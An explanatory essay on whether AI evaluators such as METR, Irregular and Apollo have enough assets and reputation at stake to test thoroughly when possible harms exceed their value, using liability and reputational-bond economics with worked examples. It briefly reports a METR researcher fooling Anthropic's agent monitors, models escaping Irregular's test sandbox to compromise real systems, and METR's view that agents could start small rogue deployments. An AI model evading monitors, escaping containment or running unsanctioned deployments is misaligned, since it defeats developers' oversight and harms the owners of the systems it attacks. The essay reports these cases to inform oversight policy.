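# Judgment-proof AI evaluators and harms larger than any firm's value

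## AI evaluators, what they can lose, and the harms in question

An AI evaluator is an organization outside an AI company that tests the company's systems or examines its safety practices, and reports what it finds. Most of this work concerns "frontier" systems, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best available. Evaluators look for abilities that could do serious damage, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon, and for signs that a system might act against its operators' wishes. Developers, the companies that build the systems, run similar tests themselves, but they have a financial interest in the results.

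People who read an AI evaluator's report can rarely repeat the work, because much of the evidence is confidential. They need another reason to believe the report, and the evaluator's reputation is one. An evaluator that passes a dangerous system risks losing the trust its future work depends on. The strength of this reason depends on how much the evaluator has to lose and how much harm a missed danger could do.

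### Who the evaluators are and what they deliver

Few organizations have the skill for the hardest tests. Sundeep Bhimireddy, head of AI at the startup Von, named METR, Apollo Research and Irregular as three of them in a CNBC article, which Antena 3 relayed in Romanian as *Un mic startup israelian, în centrul incidentelor*. The three differ in legal form and sources of income.

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a non-profit that studies AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), between March and June 2026 METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release, reviewed risk assessments that developers had written about themselves, and published its first Frontier Risk Report. For that report, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public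 information about how they use those models. One METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving model, and with modest effort he disabled or fooled the software that monitors Anthropic's agents. METR adds that the monitors would have caught him almost at once if they had also read his notes and brainstorming, as they can read a model's reasoning.

Irregular, a private company in Tel Aviv, runs "sandboxes", closed test environments where developers' models attempt hacking tasks before release. Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines* reports that Irregular's work has influenced the testing of models including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude 4. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that models had reached the public internet from Irregular's supposedly sealed environment, and the models went on to compromise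 real computer systems (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). Irregular attributed all three cases to the same fault in the test environment.

Apollo Research is a public benefit corporation, a company whose charter commits it to a public purpose alongside profit. It is best known for testing whether models deceive the people who use or train them. Governments also have evaluators. The UK AI Security Institute, a research body within the British government, tests developers' models and publishes some of the results. METR lists it as a supporter, so government and non-profit evaluators are not wholly separate.

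None of these organizations can certify that a system is safe the way a laboratory certifies a fire door. Brundage and colleagues rank audits on four levels of assurance. At the lowest level, the auditor relies heavily on what the company supplies and can draw conclusions mainly about one system's properties. At the highest, it can rule out serious deception by the company. They place the best current practice on the lowest level and consider the upper two not yet feasible. Several of them work for METR, Apollo Research or other organizations with a stake in outside auditing. That stake may bias them toward recommending more of it, but it gives them little reason to understate what auditors can do today.

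### Who pays and who grants access

METR relies on donations and has taken no funding from AI companies, but it does use large amounts of free "tokens", the units of text by which developers meter and sell use of their models. METR's founder, who posts as elizabethbarnes, has written that the organization is "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives", and gave examples including its free model access and its willingness to accept donations, within limits, from individual employees of AI laboratories. METR has since stopped accepting donations that employees of frontier companies make or direct.

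Apollo Research, by contrast, generally charges its clients a fair market price because it believes a healthy evaluation industry must support itself financially. Its conflict-of-interest policy prohibits pay that depends on the outcome, as well as separate grants or investments from organizations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Irregular likewise sells its services to developers, and works with governments. Taxpayers fund the government institutes.

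An evaluator that takes no fee still needs the developer to grant it access. Brundage and colleagues report that developers who give access to non-public material usually do so through individually negotiated contracts, and can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. Unless a law compels an audit, a developer that dislikes an evaluator's findings can decline to invite it back. An evaluator may therefore have one reputation to protect with the public and the governments that rely on its reports, and another with the handful of companies that decide whether it can work at all. Those companies may not value the same qualities as the public and governments do.

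### The question and its terms

Fear of losing its reputation can make an evaluator thorough when the harm it might miss is small. A testing laboratory that keeps approving faulty kettles loses its customers, and that loss may well be as large as the damage the kettles did. It is less clear that this fear is enough when the harm exceeds everything the evaluator owns. An evaluator worth $100 million can lose at most $100 million, whether the flaw it overlooks costs society $1 billion or $1 trillion.

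A party is *judgment-proof* when it cannot pay the full damages for which it is liable (Friedman 2025, *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*). The term also covers partial inability to pay. A firm that can pay only $100 million of a $1 billion judgment is judgment-proof for the other $900 million. Friedman separates two consequences. Victims go without full compensation, and the firm has too little reason to prevent the harm, an effect that the economist Steven Shavell set out formally in 1986. Only the second consequence bears on whether an evaluator does good work. *Care* is any costly effort that lowers the chance of harm. For an evaluator, it means testing more thoroughly and being ready to report bad news to a client who would rather not hear it.

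A court judgment is only one way for an evaluator to lose money, and perhaps not the likeliest. It is far from settled whether a court would hold an evaluator liable for a danger it missed, and Martin counted legal liability among the significant questions that the Irregular incidents left unanswered. An evaluator can also lose business because its reputation is damaged, even if no court is involved. Suppose that an evaluator's good name brings in $5 million a year more than its staff and equipment could earn in some other business. If it expects that surplus to continue indefinitely and discounts future money at 10 percent a year, the surplus is worth $50 million today. This is its *franchise value*, *V*, the present value of the above-normal profits that the firm expects from future business and would lose along with its reputation. Normal returns are excluded because the staff and equipment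 could still earn them elsewhere if the firm closed.

Economists who study reputation often treat franchise value as a *reputational bond*, a deposit that the firm forfeits if customers discover poor work. The firm hands over no actual deposit, but it behaves as if it had put up $50 million as a guarantee of its own good conduct.

*Total value*, *W*, also includes whatever else the firm could lose. If the same evaluator owns $20 million that a court could seize and carries $30 million of liability insurance, its total value is $100 million, the figure in the example above. The *harm*, *H*, is the loss to society from a catastrophe that follows the release of a dangerous system. The doubt about reputation arises when *H* is greater than *W*, so it matters whether this is likely for real evaluators and disasters.

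### How the sums compare

METR took in $13.6 million in 2024, nearly all of it in contributions, spent $8.2 million and ended the year with net assets of $5.4 million, according to its most recent published tax filing, on ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research* page. It has hired since then and is probably larger now. Irregular was raising funds in September 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 billion, according to Globes' *Irregular raising funds at $1.5b valuation*, though the terms could still change. Its investors had valued it at $450 million a year earlier.

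Financial auditing is a much older and richer industry than AI evaluation. Deloitte, one of the "Big Four" accounting networks that audit most large listed companies, reported revenue of about $70 billion for the year to May 2025.

The developers are larger still. OpenAI was valued at $1.25 trillion in November 2026, according to an unnamed source cited by Reuters (2026) in *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says*. CNBC reported the same valuation but a different sum raised, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Reportedly Raises $15B At $1.25 Trillion Valuation*. Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026. The Business Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* and Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever* both put its value at that day's close at about $1.75 trillion. Business Standard's *Anthropic makes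 a $1.8 trillion debut* gives $1.8 trillion on a "fully diluted" basis, which includes shares that employees and others have the right to receive later, while Bhuiyan (2026) gives $1.3 trillion in *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*. The closing price was $97.17 in every case, so the gap must come from the number of shares. Dividing each valuation by that price gives roughly 13 billion shares for the lowest figure and 18 billion for the others.

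Friedman offers two past disasters as reference points for the harms. Hurricane Katrina, which struck the American Gulf Coast in 2005, did an estimated $125 billion of damage, and one estimate of the cost of COVID-19 to the United States is $16 trillion. The last two columns of the table show these costs divided by each organization's figure, with all ratios rounded.

| Organization or event | Figure | What it measures | Katrina's cost divided by the figure | COVID-19's US cost divided by the figure |
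|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | $5.4 million | Net assets, end of 2024 (ProPublica) | 23,000 | 3 million |
| METR | $13.6 million | Revenue, 2024 (ProPublica) | 9,200 | 1.2 million |
| Irregular | $450 million | Valuation, September 2025 (Globes) | 280 | 36,000 |
| Irregular | $1.5 billion | Valuation in an unfinished round, September 2026 (Globes) | 83 | 10,700 |
| Deloitte | About $70 billion | Revenue, year to May 2025 | 1.8 | 230 |
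| OpenAI | $1.25 trillion | Valuation, November 2026 (Reuters) | 0.1 | 13 |
| Anthropic | $1.75 trillion | Market value, 19 November 2026 (The Business Times) | 0.07 | 9 |
| Hurricane Katrina | $125 billion | Estimated damage (Friedman) | 1 | 128 |
| COVID-19 | $16 trillion | Estimated cost to the United States (Friedman) | 0.008 | 1 |

Funding, revenue and valuation are only rough proxies for what an organization can lose. A non-profit has no owners and earns no profit, so strictly speaking METR has little franchise value. If it lost its reputation, it would lose future donations, the access that developers give it and its influence on policy. Even if its entire 2024 revenue were a surplus that continued forever, that surplus would be worth about $273 million at a discount rate of 5 percent a year, and Katrina's cost would be about 460 times as much. These financial measures also leave out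 the motives of METR's staff, since people who join a non-profit to prevent catastrophes presumably care about preventing them.

Irregular's valuation probably overstates what poor work would cost it, because investors are paying for growth. At the time of its 2025 round the company claimed only "millions" in annual revenue, according to SecurityWeek's *Irregular Raises $80 Million for AI Security Testing Lab*, and with 50 employees a price of $1.5 billion comes to $30 million per employee. Some of that money would survive a scandal, since the software, the cash and the skills of the staff would still be worth something. The events of 2026 also support this, as the valuation on offer more than tripled in a year that included the public failure of Irregular's test environments. Omer Nevo, the company's co-founder and technology chief, told Globes that the bad publicity had done no damage and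 that work with the leading laboratories had expanded. However, this is a founder's account, given while the company was looking for money, and the fault lay in how Irregular sealed off its tests. Clients might forgive that but not forgive an evaluator for declaring a dangerous model safe, which Irregular had not done.

Government institutes fit the comparison least well. The UK AI Security Institute has no shareholders with a stake to lose, and it cannot go bankrupt as a company can. After a serious miss, it could still lose ministers' confidence or its budget, or be shut down.

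The developers' valuations, too, are higher than what victims could ever collect. A share price reflects expected profits, and a catastrophe attributed to the company would wipe out many of them. Business Standard reported that Anthropic raised about $107 billion from its offering and a private placement alongside it, which is less than Hurricane Katrina cost. The company has also committed nearly $900 billion to computing infrastructure, so its suppliers would have claims of their own.

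These corrections mostly lower the amounts at stake, but they do not change the conclusion for the evaluators. Even if Irregular were worth ten times its valuation, the harm from a disaster on Katrina's scale would be eight times larger still. An evaluator with Deloitte's revenue would also face harms beyond its means, and because the Big Four are networks of legally separate national firms, a court could not reach all of that revenue through any one of them. Smaller harms would exceed the means of some evaluators but not others. A computer intrusion that cost its victims $50 million would be well within Irregular's value but far beyond METR's net assets.

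On paper, Anthropic is worth more than a thousand times as much as Irregular (arithmetic). Friedman argues that no developer could pay for a catastrophe on the scale of a pandemic. An evaluator would be unable to pay for much smaller harms. This leaves a wide range of harms, from about $1.5 billion up to the limit of a developer's own resources, for which the developer would still have more to lose from a worse disaster and its evaluator would not.

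### How large the harms might be

Friedman uses Hurricane Katrina and the coronavirus pandemic as yardsticks for the harm AI might do. He suggests that an AI system might help someone spread a virus more contagious and deadly than the coronavirus, or attack infrastructure more destructively than a hurricane. He does not estimate how likely either is, and no AI system has yet caused a disaster on the scale of Katrina, let alone a pandemic.

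The Katrina figure is in 2005 prices, so it would be higher today. In 2020, the economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers reached the $16 trillion figure for COVID-19 by adding lost output to a money value for deaths, lasting illness and poorer mental health. That is a reasonable way to measure a loss to society, but it is not a forecast of what courts would award, and many victims of a pandemic would never receive any compensation.

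Experts disagree widely about how likely the worst outcomes are. Friedman cites a 2023 survey of more than 2,500 AI experts in which the median respondent gave a 5 percent chance that AI causes an event on the level of human extinction, while a tenth of respondents put the chance at 25 percent or more. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has said 10 to 25 percent. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research underlies much of modern AI, has said more than 50 percent. A spread this wide suggests that the estimates are based more on judgment than on measurement. They also cover only one extreme event, not the likelihood or cost of a disaster that people would survive and litigate.

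Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, compare AI with civilian nuclear power, where an accident could also cause more damage than any industry could compensate. They concede that the sources and likelihood of catastrophe can seem unclear for AI but not for reactors. Engineers know how a reactor core melts, whereas the corresponding account for AI, in which a system with the wrong goals gains access to critical infrastructure, rests more on argument and partial evidence from tests.

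Some of that evidence comes from the evaluators. From its work in early 2026, METR concluded that agents inside the big developers plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It also concluded that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months. That forecast does not cover how much damage such a deployment would do.

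The premise requires only some real chance of a harm greater than the evaluator's total value, so a reader can accept it while being quite sceptical of the extreme scenarios, such as extinction or a pandemic. On the figures above, that threshold is about $1.5 billion for Irregular, or roughly one-eightieth of the damage from Katrina.

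## Why limited assets weaken the incentive to take care

Decades before anyone evaluated AI systems, economists studying accidents such as fires, explosions and oil spills explained why judgment-proof firms take too little care. J. S. Summers (1983), in *The Case of the Disappearing Defendant*, analysed the problem for parties that are indifferent to risk and cannot get insurance. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, added insurance and the decision whether to engage in a risky activity at all. Most later work starts from his version.

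Shavell starts from the same limit that applied to the evaluator worth $100 million. In his example, a person with $30,000 treats an accident that would make them liable for $100,000 the same as one that would make them liable for $30,000.

Shavell wrote about parties that cause accidents themselves and pay damages in court. An evaluator would at most fail to prevent a harm, but the same reasoning can still apply because it requires only a limit on what the evaluator can lose, whether in court or through its reputation.

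### How the model works

In Shavell's model, a party chooses how much to spend on care, *x*. Spending more lowers the probability of an accident, *p(x)*, but each additional dollar lowers it by less than the one before. An accident causes harm *H* regardless of the level of care, and the party's assets, *W*, are less than *H*. We also assume the party is risk-neutral, meaning it treats a 1 percent chance of losing $100 million as equivalent to a certain loss of $1 million.

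Society bears both the cost of care and the harm, so the best level of care is the one that minimizes

*x* + *p(x)H*.

At the level of care Shavell calls efficient, one more dollar of care reduces the expected harm by one dollar. In symbols, −*p′(x)H* = 1, where *H* is the harm and −*p′(x)* is the rate at which extra care lowers its probability.

Under strict liability, the party owes *H* for any accident it causes but can pay only *W*. It therefore minimizes

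*x* + *p(x)W*,

and stops adding care when −*p′(x)W* = 1. If *W* is a quarter of *H*, a dollar of care saves the party only a quarter of what it saves society, so the party stops while further care would still prevent more harm than it costs. Shavell proves that a party with very few assets takes no care at all, and that above some level of assets, care rises as assets rise. A risk-neutral party takes efficient care only when its assets match the harm.

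### An example with numbers

Suppose a catastrophe would cost society $10 billion, and its probability is *p(x)* = 0.01/(1 + *x*), where *x* is spending on care in millions of dollars. With no care, the probability is 1 percent. Spending $1 million halves it to 0.5 percent, and spending $9 million cuts it to 0.1 percent.

The efficient amount to spend on care is $9 million. It reduces the expected harm from $100 million to $10 million, for a total cost to society of $19 million. Spending a tenth million would reduce the expected harm by only about $0.9 million.

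For a firm with assets of *W* million dollars, the condition −*p′(x)W* = 1 becomes (1 + *x*)² = 0.01*W*. Its care under strict liability is √(0.01*W*) − 1, or zero if *W* is 100 or less. The table gives the results in millions of dollars. The firm's cost is its care plus its expected payment, and society's cost is the firm's care plus the expected harm. The last column is for negligence, a rule discussed later, under which a firm pays only if it took less than efficient care.

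| Firm's assets | Care under strict liability | Chance of catastrophe under strict liability | Firm's cost under strict liability | Society's cost under strict liability | Care under negligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 1% | 1 | 100 | 0 |
| 400 | 1 | 0.5% | 3 | 51 | 1 |
| 2,500 | 4 | 0.2% | 9 | 24 | 4 or 9 |
| 3,600 | 5 | 0.17% | 11 | 21.7 | 9 |
| 10,000 | 9 | 0.1% | 19 | 19 | 9 |

A firm with $100 million could pay for 1 percent of the harm from the catastrophe, and it takes no care to prevent it. A firm with $2.5 billion could pay for a quarter of the harm. It spends less than half the efficient amount on care, which leaves the expected harm at $20 million instead of the efficient $10 million.

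These figures follow from the formula chosen for *p(x)*, which does not describe any real evaluator. With a different formula, care might fall faster or more slowly as assets shrink. Only evidence from real firms can show how strongly their care depends on their assets.

### Too much of the risky activity

Limited assets also affect whether a firm takes on a risky activity at all. According to Shavell, a risk-neutral firm under strict liability goes ahead whenever its benefit exceeds *x* + *p(x)W*, although society gains only if the benefit exceeds *x* + *p(x)H*. In his example, an electric utility with $100 million in assets may decide to build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses, because the utility could never pay more than its $100 million.

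In the numerical example, a firm with $400 million spends $1 million on care and expects to pay $2 million in damages, so it accepts any project worth more than $3 million to it. The same project costs society $51 million. If the project is worth $10 million to the firm, the firm expects to gain $7 million while society as a whole expects to lose $41 million. Even with efficient care, the project would not be worthwhile, because it would still cost society $19 million.

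For an evaluator, the activity might be agreeing to assess a system that it lacks the time or skill to assess well. An evaluator with little to lose could accept such work for a modest fee. More careful testing would reduce the danger, but in some cases declining the work would be better.

### Why negligence gives a stronger incentive

Under negligence, a party that causes an accident pays only if its care fell below a standard set by the court. Shavell assumes that the standard is the efficient level of care, which is $9 million in the example. A firm that spends $9 million on care owes nothing if a catastrophe follows.

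The firm now compares the $9 million cost of meeting the standard with the cost of falling short. If it falls short, it chooses the same care as under strict liability, because it must pay for any accident in either case. For a firm with $400 million, falling short costs $3 million in total, so it spends only $1 million on care and accepts the risk of a judgment. For a firm with $2.5 billion, both options cost $9 million. Any firm with more than that meets the standard, even though $2.5 billion would cover little more than a quarter of the harm.

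Under negligence, the firm's spending on care jumps from $4 million to $9 million when its assets pass $2.5 billion. At that asset level, the extra $5 million halves the chance of a catastrophe. Under strict liability, care lowers the firm's expected payment only by making liability less likely, so the extra spending would cut that payment from $5 million to $2.5 million and would not be worthwhile. Under negligence, it eliminates the expected payment, because a firm that meets the standard of care is not liable.

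For firms with assets between $2.5 billion and $10 billion, negligence therefore produces efficient care where strict liability does not. Below $2.5 billion, the two rules produce the same inadequate care. Shavell acknowledges that Summers had already analysed this advantage of negligence.

Negligence has its own weakness, which affects rich and poor firms alike. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, explains that a party that takes due care ignores the harm it may still cause, and so engages in the activity too often. In the example, a firm that meets the standard takes on any project worth more than $9 million to it, even though the project costs society $19 million. A solvent firm under strict liability would take it on only if it was worth more than $19 million to the firm.

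### Softer standards for firms with few assets

If a firm finds the efficient standard of care too expensive to meet, a court can sometimes get it to take more care by setting a lower standard. Ganuza and Gómez (2003), in *Optimal Negligence Rule under Limited Liability*, prove that the best standard for such a firm is the highest one that costs it no more than being negligent.

In the example, negligence costs a firm with $400 million in assets $3 million in care and expected liability. If the court demands $9 million of care, the firm ignores the standard and spends $1 million. If the court demands $3 million or very slightly less, the firm complies. The chance of a catastrophe then falls from 0.5 percent to 0.25 percent, and society's total expected cost falls from $51 million to $28 million. Efficient care would reduce that cost to $19 million, but the firm has too little at stake for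 any negligence standard to make it spend more than $3 million on care.

A court or regulator may have to set one standard for a whole industry. Suppose some firms have $400 million and the rest have $10 billion. Under a standard of $9 million, the rich firms take efficient care and the poor ones take very little, while under a standard of $3 million every firm spends $3 million on care. In this example, the lower standard is better for society once more than about 28 percent of the firms are poor. Ganuza and Gómez show that the best common standard depends on how assets are distributed across firms as well as on their average wealth.

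Ganuza and Gómez also concede that if firms can change how much they own, a standard that falls with their assets encourages them to run risky activities through companies with very little money. However, in a later paper, *Soft Negligence Standards and the Strategic Choice of Firm Size* (2011), they find that softer standards still perform better than both efficient standards and strict liability when firms choose their own asset levels, because lower standards encourage firms to be larger. Lower standards probably have this effect because a firm that can afford to meet the standard expects to pay no damages, so it gains less from keeping its assets out of a court's reach.

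### When negligence loses its advantage

The analysis so far assumes that a negligent firm pays for any catastrophe that follows. Courts may also ask whether due care would have prevented the accident. *A New Positive Economic Theory of Negligence* (Grady, 1983) distinguishes a rule that makes a negligent party liable for all the resulting harm from one that makes it liable only for accidents that due care would have avoided.

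Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan (2005), in *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers*, show that under the narrower rule, negligence loses its advantage in Shavell's model. For example, if the firm with $2.5 billion spends $4 million on care, the chance of a catastrophe is 0.2 percent, but it would have been 0.1 percent even if the firm had met the standard. The firm is therefore liable for only half of the possible catastrophes, and its expected payment is $2.5 million instead of $5 million. It will not spend another $5 million on care to avoid that payment. The same arithmetic holds for every firm whose assets are less than the harm, so all of them take only as much care as they would under strict liability. Softer standards also fail because they too depend on a large saving for firms that comply.

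An evaluator could argue that a thorough evaluation would have missed the danger too, and this defence would often be plausible because even the best current tests can rule out very little.

Courts can also misjudge how much care a party took. Shavell's 2005 survey concludes that if these errors are small, parties tend to take somewhat more care than the standard requires, as a margin of safety. The result is less clear for large errors. Courts have no settled standard for how thorough an AI evaluation should be, so an evaluator could not be confident that good work would protect it from liability. Good work would then be worth less to it, and the jump in care would probably shrink or disappear.

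### Why such firms avoid buying insurance

A liability insurer can pay what the firm cannot, but the firm may have little reason to buy insurance because it would have to pay for the cover while much of the benefit would go to other people.

Suppose the firm with $2.5 billion takes $4 million of care under strict liability. A fair premium for $10 billion of cover, equal to the insurer's expected payout, would be $20 million. Without insurance, the firm expects to pay only $5 million in damages. The other $15 million of the premium would compensate victims for losses that the firm would never have covered itself.

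The firm would still refuse insurance if the insurer could observe its care and adjust the premium to match. If insured, it would do best to spend the efficient $9 million on care and $10 million on the premium. The $19 million total equals society's cost, but it is $10 million more than the firm pays if it stays uninsured. Shavell proves that a risk-neutral party whose assets are less than the harm never buys insurance voluntarily.

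Some firms and many individuals are "risk-averse", meaning they will pay extra to avoid a large loss. Shavell finds that these parties buy no insurance when their assets are below a critical level. Above that level, they buy full cover and take efficient care if the insurer can observe their care. If it cannot, the critical level is higher, and parties above it buy only partial cover and generally do not take efficient care.

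Insurers can check fairly easily that a plant has installed a safety device, but it is harder to check how well the plant trains its operators. Checking the thoroughness of an AI evaluation is probably more like checking training, since an insurer would have to judge which tests the evaluator should have run and how hard it looked for problems.

In Shavell's model, nobody buys insurance under negligence, because a party can avoid liability by meeting the standard of care. He notes that risk-averse parties might buy some if they were uncertain how a court would judge their care. This reluctance to insure is one argument for compulsory insurance or minimum asset requirements, although both have drawbacks.

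### Firms that cannot pay and firms that are never caught

A firm may also escape paying because nobody connects it with the harm. Economists long treated this as the same problem as a lack of assets, and Summers's "disappearing defendant" became a name for both. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan separate the two problems. A lack of assets caps what a firm pays, while a chance of escaping detection reduces its expected payment in proportion to the harm.

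In Shavell's model, a chance of escaping liability can weaken the incentive to take care as much as limited assets do. A firm that could pay for a $10 billion catastrophe in full but has only a 25 percent chance of being held liable expects to lose $2.5 billion if one occurs. A firm that is certain to be held liable but has only $2.5 billion expects to lose the same amount. Under strict liability, both spend $4 million on care.

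The two firms behave differently if the possible harm doubles to $20 billion. If the firm that often escapes liability can still pay in full, its expected payment doubles and it raises its spending on care to about $6.1 million. The firm with $2.5 billion has no more to lose than before, so it still spends $4 million. The efficient amount would be about $13.1 million. Courts could correct the first firm's incentive by multiplying damages by four, if it had enough assets to pay them. Larger damages would have no effect on the second firm, because it already stands to lose everything.

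The two firms also respond differently when care, such as carrying lifeboats, reduces the size of a harm instead of its probability. Suppose a catastrophe has a fixed 1 percent chance of occurring, and a $5 million precaution would reduce the harm from $10 billion to $5 billion. The precaution reduces expected harm by $50 million. A solvent firm with a 25 percent chance of being held liable saves $12.5 million in expected liability, so it buys the precaution. A firm with $2.5 billion in assets would lose everything if held liable, with or without the precaution, so it saves nothing. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan find that under strict liability, a firm with limited assets takes either efficient care or none. Care is worthwhile for such a firm only if it has enough assets to pay for the remaining harm.

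In one case, limited assets can lead to too much care. Shavell assumes that care does not reduce the assets available to pay damages, as when care takes the form of effort. If a firm buys its care with money, each dollar it spends is a dollar that a court can no longer take. T. R. Beard showed in 1990 that this works like a subsidy, and *A Note on Optimal Care by Wealth-Constrained Injurers* (Miceli and Segerson, 2002) restates his result more simply. If the chance of an accident is *p(x)*, a dollar of care costs the firm only 1 − *p(x)* dollars, so some firms will spend more than the efficient amount.

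The subsidy can also reverse which of the two liability rules produces more care. MacMinn (2002), in *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, finds that strict liability can produce more care than negligence when care costs money. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan attribute this to the smaller subsidy under negligence, a narrower rule that makes a firm less likely to pay damages.

For rare catastrophes, though, the effect is tiny. In the example, the subsidy is never more than one cent per dollar, and no firm spends more than about $5,000 above the efficient $9 million. The subsidy therefore does little to offset the shortage of care among firms whose assets are small compared with the harm.

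An evaluator might have both limited assets and only a modest chance that anyone would trace a catastrophe to its work. Each reduces the loss it expects from a catastrophe, and the two reductions multiply. If the firm with $2.5 billion also had only a 25 percent chance of being held liable, it would expect to lose $625 million from a catastrophe, and its spending on care would fall from $4 million to $1.5 million.

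## How reputation works as a bond, and what limits its size

A firm with too few assets to fear a court may still fear losing its customers. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, worked out when that fear alone will keep a seller honest. They deliberately assumed that neither courts nor anyone else enforces contracts, so a seller in their model delivers what it promised only because buyers would otherwise stop dealing with it.

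### When honesty is worth more than cheating

Buyers often cannot judge a product's quality until they have paid for it. A seller can exploit this by charging for high quality and delivering the minimum. In Klein and Leffler's model, this works for one period. After that, every buyer knows the firm cheated, and nobody pays it for high quality again. The seller therefore keeps its promise only if the present value of the profits it would forfeit exceeds the one-time gain from cheating.

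Let *S* be the seller's yearly surplus above normal returns. Let *r* be the interest rate and *G* the extra profit from one year of cheating. If the surplus would otherwise continue indefinitely, its present value is *S*/*r*, and honesty pays when

*S*/*r* > *G*.

At an interest rate of 10 percent, the seller stays honest unless a year of cheating would bring in extra profit of more than ten times its yearly surplus.

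Price competition can eliminate this bond. If rivals drive the price down to the cost of producing high quality, *S* is zero and a seller who cheats has nothing to lose. Buyers who understand this will pay only for the minimum quality, so the better product disappears even though some of them would have paid for it. To prevent this, the price has to stay above cost for as long as the seller is in business. Klein and Leffler compare the difference to "protection money" that buyers pay to make the seller deliver the promised quality.

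A higher price also makes cheating more profitable, since a cheating firm collects it too. A high enough price still usually deters cheating, provided that the firm cannot expand its sales enormously by cheating. At an interest rate of 5 percent, "enormously" means adding more than 20 times its honest output. An evaluator that skipped most of its tests could take on more work with the same staff, but probably not that much more.

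The model assumes that news of cheating reaches all buyers by the next period, that they never forget it, and that the cheat cannot return to the industry under a new name. These assumptions are reasonable for a restaurant but much less so for an AI evaluation, because a system with an undetected flaw may behave well for years. Klein and Leffler acknowledge that if word spreads imperfectly, the surplus must be larger to keep sellers honest. Delay also reduces the penalty. If an evaluator with a $50 million bond expects poor work to stay hidden for five years, it expects to keep its surplus until then, and the later loss is worth only $31 million today.

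To isolate the financial motive, Klein and Leffler also assume that managers place no value on honesty in itself. Their model can therefore show only how far the fear of losing money would keep an evaluator honest.

The size of the bond also depends on how long the firm expects to stay in business. If everyone knows when a seller will close, it has no future sales to protect in its last period, so buyers expect it to cheat then and will pay only for minimum quality. It then has nothing to protect in the period before either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. The bond can survive if buyers know that the firm will close eventually but not when. An evaluator that is privately sure its funding will run out next year has almost no bond left, whatever its clients believe.

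### Other clients as collateral

DeAngelo (1981), in *Auditor size and audit quality*, applied similar reasoning to financial auditors, who are paid by the companies they examine. She defined audit quality as the market's estimate of the probability that an auditor will both discover a problem in the client's accounts and report it. An AI evaluator's work also consists of discovering problems and reporting them.

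*On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing* (Simunic and Stein, 1986) sets out the steps of DeAngelo's argument, which she made over two papers. Auditing a new client is expensive because the auditor has to learn how the business works. Competing auditors therefore bid less than the first year will cost them, and expect to make up the loss later, when they know the business and their rivals do not. The client can use these later profits to pressure its auditor, which would lose them if the client switched firms. However, the auditor also earns such profits from its other clients, and it could lose all of those profits if the other clients learned that it had covered up for the first. DeAngelo called the profits from other clients a "collateral bond".

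Suppose an evaluator carries out 20 engagements a year, each for a different client, and earns $250,000 above normal returns on each. That totals $5 million a year, which is worth $50 million when discounted at 10 percent, the same bond as in the earlier example. Each client accounts for $2.5 million of it. If the evaluator hides a finding to please one client, it protects $2.5 million and risks the other $47.5 million. An evaluator with only two such clients would risk $2.5 million to protect the same amount. DeAngelo concluded that larger audit firms would be more independent of any one client.

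Evaluators of frontier AI have few possible clients. If four developers supplied the 20 engagements in equal numbers, each would account for $12.5 million of the bond, and an evaluator that was lenient with one would have only three times as much to lose from the others. Those three might not leave, because a developer that would welcome a lenient evaluation has little reason to drop an evaluator for being lenient with a competitor, unless governments or the public stop accepting that evaluator's reports. The bond therefore has value only if the people who read the reports can make developers care about the reports' quality.

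Simunic and Stein were sceptical of the argument even for auditors. Nobody had shown that the learning costs were significant. Even if they were, the bond would weaken as the auditor recovered its initial loss, and auditors kept their clients for about 20 years on average. They also thought it extreme to assume that an auditor caught cheating would lose every other client, since it might move to a less demanding part of the market. If the evaluator in the example could still earn a surplus of $1 million a year after a scandal, it would forfeit $40 million instead of $50 million.

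Francis, an accounting researcher whose early studies suggested that larger auditors do better work, as predicted, has said that more recent research finds this only under specific conditions. Elemes found, as RSM (2015) reported, that small auditors might even have an advantage in quality when auditing private British companies, where lawsuits over bad reporting are rare and regulators pay little attention. A large bond may have little effect if the auditor does not expect to forfeit it.

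### What counts toward the $50 million

Revenue overstates the size of the bond. If the evaluator charges $1 million for each engagement, its revenue is $20 million a year, but $15 million of that pays for staff, computing and capital at the rates they could earn elsewhere. Treating all the revenue as surplus would give a bond of $200 million, four times the true figure of $50 million.

Staff can find other work even after a scandal. Many employees of Arthur Andersen, the audit firm that collapsed in 2002 after the Enron scandal, found work at the other large audit firms, according to *The Market for Liars* (McLennan and Park, 2003). An evaluator's testers might likewise move to a rival or to a developer. Unless the scandal damages their personal reputations, the testers have much less to lose than the owners, even though they decide how carefully to run each test.

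Some assets have little value outside the firm. Suppose the evaluator spent $10 million on test software that a rival would buy for $2 million. The other $8 million depends on the evaluator staying in business, so Klein and Leffler would count it as part of the collateral. They note that even an asset with a ready buyer provides a little security, because the firm loses the return on it while arranging the sale.

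The size of the bond also depends on how long the surplus will last and how heavily the owners discount the future. The table changes one assumption in the example at a time.

| Assumption | Surplus in the first year | Bond |
|---|---|---|
| 20 engagements at $250,000 each, lasting indefinitely, discounted at 10 percent | $5 million | $50 million |
| Discount rate of 20 percent | $5 million | $25 million |
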